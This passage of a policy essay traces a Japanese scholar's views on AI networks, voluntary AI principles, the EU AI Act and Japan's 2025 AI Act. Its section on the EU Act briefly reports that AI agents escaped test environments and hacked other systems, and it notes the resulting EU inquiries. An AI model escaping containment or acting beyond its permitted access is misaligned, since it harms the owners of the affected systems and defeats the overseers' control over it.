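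It weakens further where there is no bottleneck. The strictest interconnection rules apply to carriers that control the lines into homes and offices, which rivals can seldom afford to duplicate. Someone turned away by one translation service can usually go to another, so a duty to serve would burden the provider and achieve little. The duty would matter much more if every clinic in a town took bookings only through one company's AI agent. Fukuda limited his claim to services of high social necessity, which covers the clinics, but a necessary service may not be a bottleneck. An immigrant may need translation and still have five suppliers to choose from. Fukuda's wording adds to the difficulty because he spoke of access to the network a person *wants*, which a substitute would not provide.

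Data could be the missing bottleneck, because a rival may write equally good software and still lack the data that only a large number of users can supply. Giving users a right to access the dominant AI service might make matters worse by bringing that service more users, and therefore more data, leaving its rivals further behind. Inclusion and fair competition would then conflict, a possibility Fukuda did not discuss in the talk. Interconnection, by contrast, weakens a dominant carrier because a small carrier's customers can call the dominant carrier's subscribers without switching. Requiring the dominant AI provider to link its system with those of its rivals, or to share data with them, would be closer to interconnection, but it would give more companies access to personal data, increasing another of the risks he had listed.

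### The replies at the roundtable

None of the other speakers directly addressed the claim to access. Kuninobu Takeda, a competition lawyer at Osaka University, came closest in his talk, *AIとビッグデータに関する競争法上の問題* ("Competition-Law Problems of AI and Big Data"). He described worldwide concern about the concentration of data in companies such as Google and Facebook, and noted that the Japanese government had promised in June 2018 to draw up principles on platforms' social responsibility and fairness to users by the end of that year.

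In the discussion, Hiroshi Nakagawa of RIKEN compared free online services to commercial television, which a broadcasting ethics body controls to some extent without a statute. Takeda replied that lawyers had already used television to work out whether a free service has a market. Free channels and pay channels compete for the same viewers, and whether to charge is a business decision, so a platform cannot escape competition law by charging nothing. This matters for Fukuda's "affordable" terms because a free service passes any test of price, but its users may provide data in return. A right of access would also have to cover the terms on which they do so.

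Nakagawa also pressed Alexander Wulf, who had spoken on transparency, about the articles of the EU's data protection regulation that let people question automated decisions about them. He doubted that a company could explain a deep learning system even if the law required it to. Wulf agreed that the technical remedies were still at an early stage.

The exchange on self-driving cars came closest to Fukuda's idea of a network. Nakagawa objected that people discuss these cars as if only the car had AI, when in a city the roadside equipment must also watch for pedestrians and warn the car. Sanbe, a practising lawyer, said existing law would have trouble with accidents in such a system. The victim ordinarily has to prove fault, and a manufacturer can escape liability for a defect that nobody could have recognised with the scientific knowledge available when it delivered the car. He expected that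 victims would need new legislation, insurance or action by companies to get compensation. Nakagawa added that lawyers want accident rates to divide responsibility, but these can only come from driving on real roads, which nobody wants to allow until responsibility is settled. He and Narihara saw a use for special trial zones.

Nakagawa then asked Narihara who should decide what the law is for. Narihara answered that the public should decide through democratic procedures, not experts among themselves. But AI networks cross the national borders within which democracies work. If the G7 or the OECD writes the rules, people elsewhere may suspect that a few rich countries and their elites have decided for everyone. Narihara said he did not know how to give such rules democratic legitimacy.

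## From voluntary principles to the question of binding law, 2018–2026

By the time of the Kyoto symposium, the ministry's conference had turned its attention from AI developers to AI users. Its draft report of mid-2018 contained ten AI Utilization Principles, which the conference published as guidelines in August 2019, with explanations and practical advice. Like the Draft AI R&D Guidelines, they were non-regulatory and non-binding.

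The principles address data providers and users, and "users" again includes companies that sell AI services to others. The table lists these principles alongside the 2017 ones for developers.

| Utilization principle | What it asks | Closest developer principle |
|---|---|---|
| Proper use | Use AI within a proper scope, with a proper division of roles between people and AI and among users | None |
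| Proper learning | Keep in mind the quality of the data an AI learns from | None |
| Collaboration | Keep in mind how AI systems and services link up, and that links can cause or amplify risks | Collaboration |
| Safety | Avoid harm to people and property, for example through machinery that an AI moves | Safety |
| Security | Keep in mind the security of the system or service | Security |
| Privacy | Take care not to infringe other people's privacy or one's own | Privacy |
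| Dignity and autonomy | Respect human dignity and individual autonomy | Ethics |
| Fairness | Keep in mind that an AI's judgments may be biased, and avoid unjust discrimination | Ethics |
| Transparency | Keep in mind whether people can explain the AI's results | Transparency |
| Accountability | Try to answer to those affected | Accountability |

Controllability and user assistance have no counterpart, because a clinic that rents an AI service cannot redesign its controls. The two new principles deal with what happens after a system leaves its developer, a problem Maruyama had raised in 2016.

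The verb "keep in mind" (留意する) makes several of the principles very weak, because a company that considers a risk and carries on anyway has arguably complied.

### The public comments of 2018

The ministry published six submissions in *ＡＩネットワーク社会推進会議 報告書２０１８（案）に関する意見募集に対して提出された意見* ("Comments Submitted on the Draft 2018 Report"). One person's proposals, on subjects such as fertility treatment and space colonies, fill 33 of the collection's 51 pages. The other five submissions came from Fujitsu, the messaging company LINE, a business association and two groups of technologists and legal scholars. No consumer group or trade union took part, so the comments mainly show what industry and its advisers thought of the principles.

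The most detailed submission contained 58 comments by Kawada, a systems architect; Tanaka, a law professor at Niigata University; and Yamashita, a technical executive at IBM Japan. They opposed the principles but did not want AI left unregulated. If the government wished to regulate it, they wanted proper legislation.

Yamashita argued that companies decide how to respond to a rule by calculating the risk of breaking it. They could do this for leaks of personal data because an earlier case involving Yahoo BB had set a going rate of about ¥500 per record. They cannot do it for a vague principle, and public opinion may later condemn conduct that nobody had called wrong at the time. Yamashita therefore wanted no guidelines until lawmakers could define a violation and set the amount a company would pay for it. This would give companies certainty but leave the public with neither a law nor guidelines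 in the meantime, and lawmakers can seldom define a new harm before it has happened.

Tanaka asked whether the principles were only rules of conduct or whether courts might apply them too. A judge deciding whether a company was negligent could, for instance, treat a government guideline as evidence of what a careful company does. The principles would then have legal effects without having been enacted. Tanaka also asked the conference to state that later revisions would not apply to existing products.

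Several comments concerned definitions. The July 2017 guidelines had defined AI software as software that can change its own output or program through learning while in use. Kawada pointed out that this covers every program that rewrites its own code, and compared it to defining human beings as warm-blooded animals. A task force on AI at a research institute for information law, led by Fujio Toriumi, added that programmers would soon use AI libraries everywhere, so almost any online service would count as an "AI service". It wanted to delete the principles on security, privacy, dignity and fairness because they apply to all products.

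Kawada also wanted to delete the collaboration principle, arguing that companies should be free to keep their systems closed and that people's ability to disconnect a system matters more than their ability to connect it. To address the danger that a few AIs become too powerful, Kawada pointed to the essential facilities doctrine in competition law, which can require the owner of something rivals cannot do without to share it. Like interconnection, the doctrine helps competitors, but it does less for the users whose access concerned Fukuda.

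Fujitsu was more supportive of the project but doubted that developers would follow principles voluntarily. It suggested audits like those in computer security, strict for socially important systems and light for hobby software, because compliance costs money. It also expected AIs from different industries to interact on one network, and asked for rules on data exchange between AIs with different purposes and for protocols that would let autonomous systems restrain each other. LINE welcomed a footnote that allowed for trade secrets under the transparency principle, and noted that two companies linking their systems may not need a common standard.

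The conference kept all ten principles in 2019, but the comments had shown that even companies with little desire for regulation saw a problem with unenforced rules.

### Japan's part in the OECD principles

On 22 May 2019, the OECD adopted five AI principles of its own and five recommendations to governments, none of them legally binding. The principles cover inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness and safety, and accountability.

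In the Kyoto talk, Fukuda traced the OECD's work to the Japanese minister's proposal at Takamatsu in 2016. He credited this account to the keynote speech that Wyckoff, an OECD director, had given at the same symposium. The form of the OECD text supports this account, since the text combines principles with advice to governments, as the ministry's secretariat had planned.

Members of the ministry's conference also took part in the OECD's work themselves. Its vice-chair, Susumu Hirano, was Japan's joint representative in the OECD's expert group on AI and attended the group's Paris meeting in September 2018, according to Hirano (2025), *AI法案とAI制度研究会* ("The AI Bill and the AI System Study Panel"). The chair, Osamu Sudoh, lists two OECD expert groups on the later subjects of AI risk and AI futures in Sudoh (2025), *先進的生成AIシステムとAI人材育成* ("Advanced Generative AI Systems and Training People for AI").

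Japan's contribution to the content of the OECD principles is harder to determine. The Takamatsu list included transparency, safety and accountability, but by 2019 many other bodies had also proposed them. The most distinctively Japanese principle, collaboration between AI networks, did not become one of the OECD's five. The OECD defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and the definition did not mention the network around it.

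Fukuda's role is known almost entirely from his 2022 Osaka University profile, where he wrote that some of his research findings were reflected in the deliberations of ministry meetings and in Japan's contributions to the OECD. He did not identify a meeting, a document or a passage. His former post at the ministry's institute makes the claim plausible, but it is his own description, and it does not make him an author of either set of principles.

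### The argument from borders

In Kyoto, Fukuda argued for common international rules because networks carry benefits and harms immediately from digital to physical space and from one country to another. Customs officers can stop a dangerous toy at the port, but they cannot stop a fault that arrives over a network. He concluded that separate national laws may not contain such harms.

If a hospital in Osaka schedules its operations with an AI service that runs on servers abroad, and the provider installs a faulty update overnight, no Japanese official has a chance to inspect the update before it takes effect. Japan could still require the hospital to keep a manual backup, or fine the provider if it has customers or property in Japan. Fukuda's argument is therefore strong against border inspection but weaker against national law in general, which can act on people and companies within its reach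 even when the fault began elsewhere. The argument is strongest when the source of the harm does no business in Japan.

The argument also leaves open whether common rules should be voluntary. Sudoh had proposed that the guidelines be both international and non-binding, but a treaty can make international rules binding. The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI, human rights and democracy for signature in September 2024, and Japan signed it in February 2025.

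### The position of 2022

By 2022, Fukuda had two criticisms of the international guidelines. He wrote in the Osaka profile that they did not cover the formation and use of AI networks as a whole, and that making them effective was a problem because they were not binding. He noted that the EU was considering legislation that would vary with the risk in each field of use. His research would examine, among other things, whether such legislation was appropriate.

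The first criticism follows from his definition of an AI network. In the navigation app example, a city whose traffic signals send wrong data might neither develop nor use AI, so principles for developers and users of AI do not apply to it.

Between his 2018 talk and the profile four years later, Fukuda mostly changed the question he was asking. In 2018 he asked at what level rules should be made. In the profile he asked how far the existing rules reach and what would make people follow them. This was not a conversion from voluntary principles to law, since he had not argued in the talk that voluntary rules would be enough and had already assigned lawmakers a long list of tasks. In the profile he promised only to study whether risk-based legislation was suitable. Still, he had earlier doubted that this kind of law would be effective if countries acted separately, and he now took it seriously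 without explaining in the profile how it would overcome the problem of borders.

### The EU AI Act as a test

The EU's law entered into force in August 2024. According to the ministry's summary, it sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, bans those that threaten people's safety or fundamental rights, and requires an assessment before high-risk systems go on the market. Providers of general-purpose models, which can serve many uses, must prepare technical documentation and disclose information about training data. If a model poses systemic risk, for example because its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, the provider must also evaluate it and report serious incidents.

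The Act avoids the customs problem by imposing duties on any provider that puts a model on the European market, wherever the provider is based. The Next Web (August 2026), in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...", reported that since 2 August 2026 the European Commission can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Few large companies would give up the European market to avoid these rules.

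Foreign companies often adopt European rules for this reason. Lawyers call this the Brussels effect. Fukuda's centre at Osaka, which studies the ethical, legal and social issues of technology, lent its name to three seminars between December 2024 and March 2025 on how Japanese companies should prepare for the EU Act. The centre lists them in its annual report, *年次報告書 2024* (2026).

Other evidence favours Fukuda. In 2026 the American developers Anthropic and OpenAI both disclosed that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. This resembles the harm he described, since it spread over a network before any authority could intervene. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to "EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports" (The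 Next Web, October 2026). Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, wrote that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as December. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, according to The Next Web. If they are right, a duty that begins when a company sells a model comes too late to prevent harm done by a model still in testing.

The test is also incomplete. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, so nobody can yet say how well they work ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," The National Law Review, July 2026). These duties, which vary by field of use, are the part of the European plan that interested Fukuda in 2022.

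On the evidence so far, the border argument is right that a single jurisdiction cannot contain every harm that travels over a network. But binding rules in one large market can still have an effect, because they can change how foreign companies behave. Japan is a smaller market with less of this power, so it has more reason than the EU to want common rules.

### Japan's AI Act of 2025

Japan had relied on guidelines while the EU legislated, but some Japanese scholars wanted more than guidelines. According to Hitotsubashi University's summary of his July 2024 article, the law professor Naoto Ikegai argued that generative AI had expanded the risks under discussion to include those to the information environment. He wanted Japan to examine a legal framework under which AI providers would assess and reduce risks themselves.

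The government set out its approach on 2 August 2024. In *「政府によるAIの適正な調達と利用」に関する政策動向* ("Policy Trends in Government Procurement and Use of AI"), Fumiko Kudo (2024) quotes the prime minister's four principles: to combine safety with innovation, keep the system flexible, follow international guidelines, and have the government buy and use AI properly. Guidelines would remain the base, and measures would depend on the size of the risk.

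Kudo works at Fukuda's centre and sat on the Cabinet Office panel that prepared the legislation, according to her OECD profile, *Fumiko Kudo*. Hirano also sat on the panel, so the ministry's earlier work on guidelines was directly linked to the new law.

The Diet passed the Act on 28 May 2025. Most of it took effect on 4 June and the rest on 1 September, according to a newsletter by the law firm One Asia Lawyers. Its purpose is to respond to the risks of AI while promoting research and use, according to Keita Nakayama of Waseda University in *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025, on trends and basic problems in Japanese policy for AI). Most of its articles give tasks to the national and local governments. Private companies have general responsibilities but face no penalties. The Act provides for a basic plan, a strategy headquarters under the cabinet, and official guidelines. It also lets the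 government investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give advice on the results.

The AI business guidelines describe in detail what companies are expected to do. The ministry and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry first issued them in April 2024 to replace their earlier separate texts, including the AI Utilization Principles. The lawyer Izumi Hayashi (2026), who is not Fukuda's co-author, notes that version 1.1 set out ten principles for developers, providers and users. Fair competition is one of them, but linking AI systems is no longer a principle and appears only as a point about interoperability under the heading of innovation. Version 1.2 followed in March 2026, and the government's second basic plan in July.

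Japan's Act does little to test the border argument, because it imposes hardly any separate national duties that could fail. It only partly answers Fukuda's doubt about effectiveness. Officials now have a statutory basis to ask questions and publish their findings, which may embarrass a company into behaving better, but a company that ignores the guidelines still pays no fine. His other criticism also stands, because the guidelines classify people by whether they develop, provide or use AI, and the city with the faulty traffic signals still does none of these.

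Public procurement gives the government one stronger instrument. Kudo noted that it amounts to about 10 to 15 per cent of GDP in OECD countries, and that governments increasingly use it to pursue policy goals. If the state makes its guidelines a condition of its contracts, as the ministry's secretariat suggested in 2016, they become binding on its suppliers.

### Fukuda's work since 2020

As far as is known, Fukuda has not published a view on either Act as adopted or on generative AI. It would be wrong to infer one from the 2022 profile, which he wrote before both laws, or from his colleagues' opinions. In September 2024 the newspaper Nikkei interviewed Sanbe, the lawyer who had spoken at Fukuda's Kyoto roundtable and is now an invited professor at the centre. The headline called for an urgent Japanese response to Western regulation, but the interview is evidence only of Sanbe's view.

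According to the centre's annual report, Fukuda headed its general research division and taught the theory of legislation at the law school in the year to March 2025. His projects had expanded beyond AI to digital planning for urban disasters and solar power combined with farming. He co-wrote two of the centre's research notes that year. One, with Sanbe and others, covers the legal and ethical issues of virtual spaces built from laser scans of real places. The other covers how Japanese law relates science and technology policy to academic policy.

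Fukuda remained connected to the ministry. He appears under telecommunications law, media law and AI in ministry lists from April 2025 and July 2026. The 2026 list also includes Hayashi, Narihara and Takeda. The lists probably belong to the study group on information and communications law. According to KAKEN, he spoke there on the interconnection duty in 2019.

His most direct involvement with an actual use of AI was a project on child abuse, planned to run from June 2023 to March 2026 with a budget of ¥6.37 million. Reiko Okamoto of Osaka's medical school led it, and Fukuda, one of three co-investigators, was responsible for its ethical, legal and social side. Japanese municipalities hold health records on mothers and children from before birth but make little use of them. According to KAKEN, the team wanted to find out how an AI could screen these records for families at risk, and what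 introducing such screening nationwide would require.

The first year went badly because the grant arrived late and a member who was to do much of the work went on parental leave. The team held one meeting and reviewed existing risk checklists and reports on children's deaths. It planned to interview child protection officials, public health experts and policymakers the following year, work with data from one city, and finish with a prototype and recommendations to the government. KAKEN's record covers only the first year, so it is unclear whether the team built the prototype.

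Errors are a serious problem in this kind of screening. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 families are at risk, and that the AI correctly identifies 90 per cent of those at risk and 90 per cent of the others. It would flag 90 families correctly and 990 wrongly, so more than nine in ten of the flagged families would not be at risk. Health visitors can correct these errors if they treat a flag as a reason to look more closely, but a flag that passes automatically to the police or a school could do lasting damage.

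The case also differs from the ones behind Fukuda's claim to access because a family does not ask for this service and cannot switch to another provider. The family needs to know that the municipality has flagged it, and to be able to challenge the result, more than it needs affordable access to the AI. A voluntary principle protects families poorly because they have no bargaining power over the authority that is supposed to follow it.
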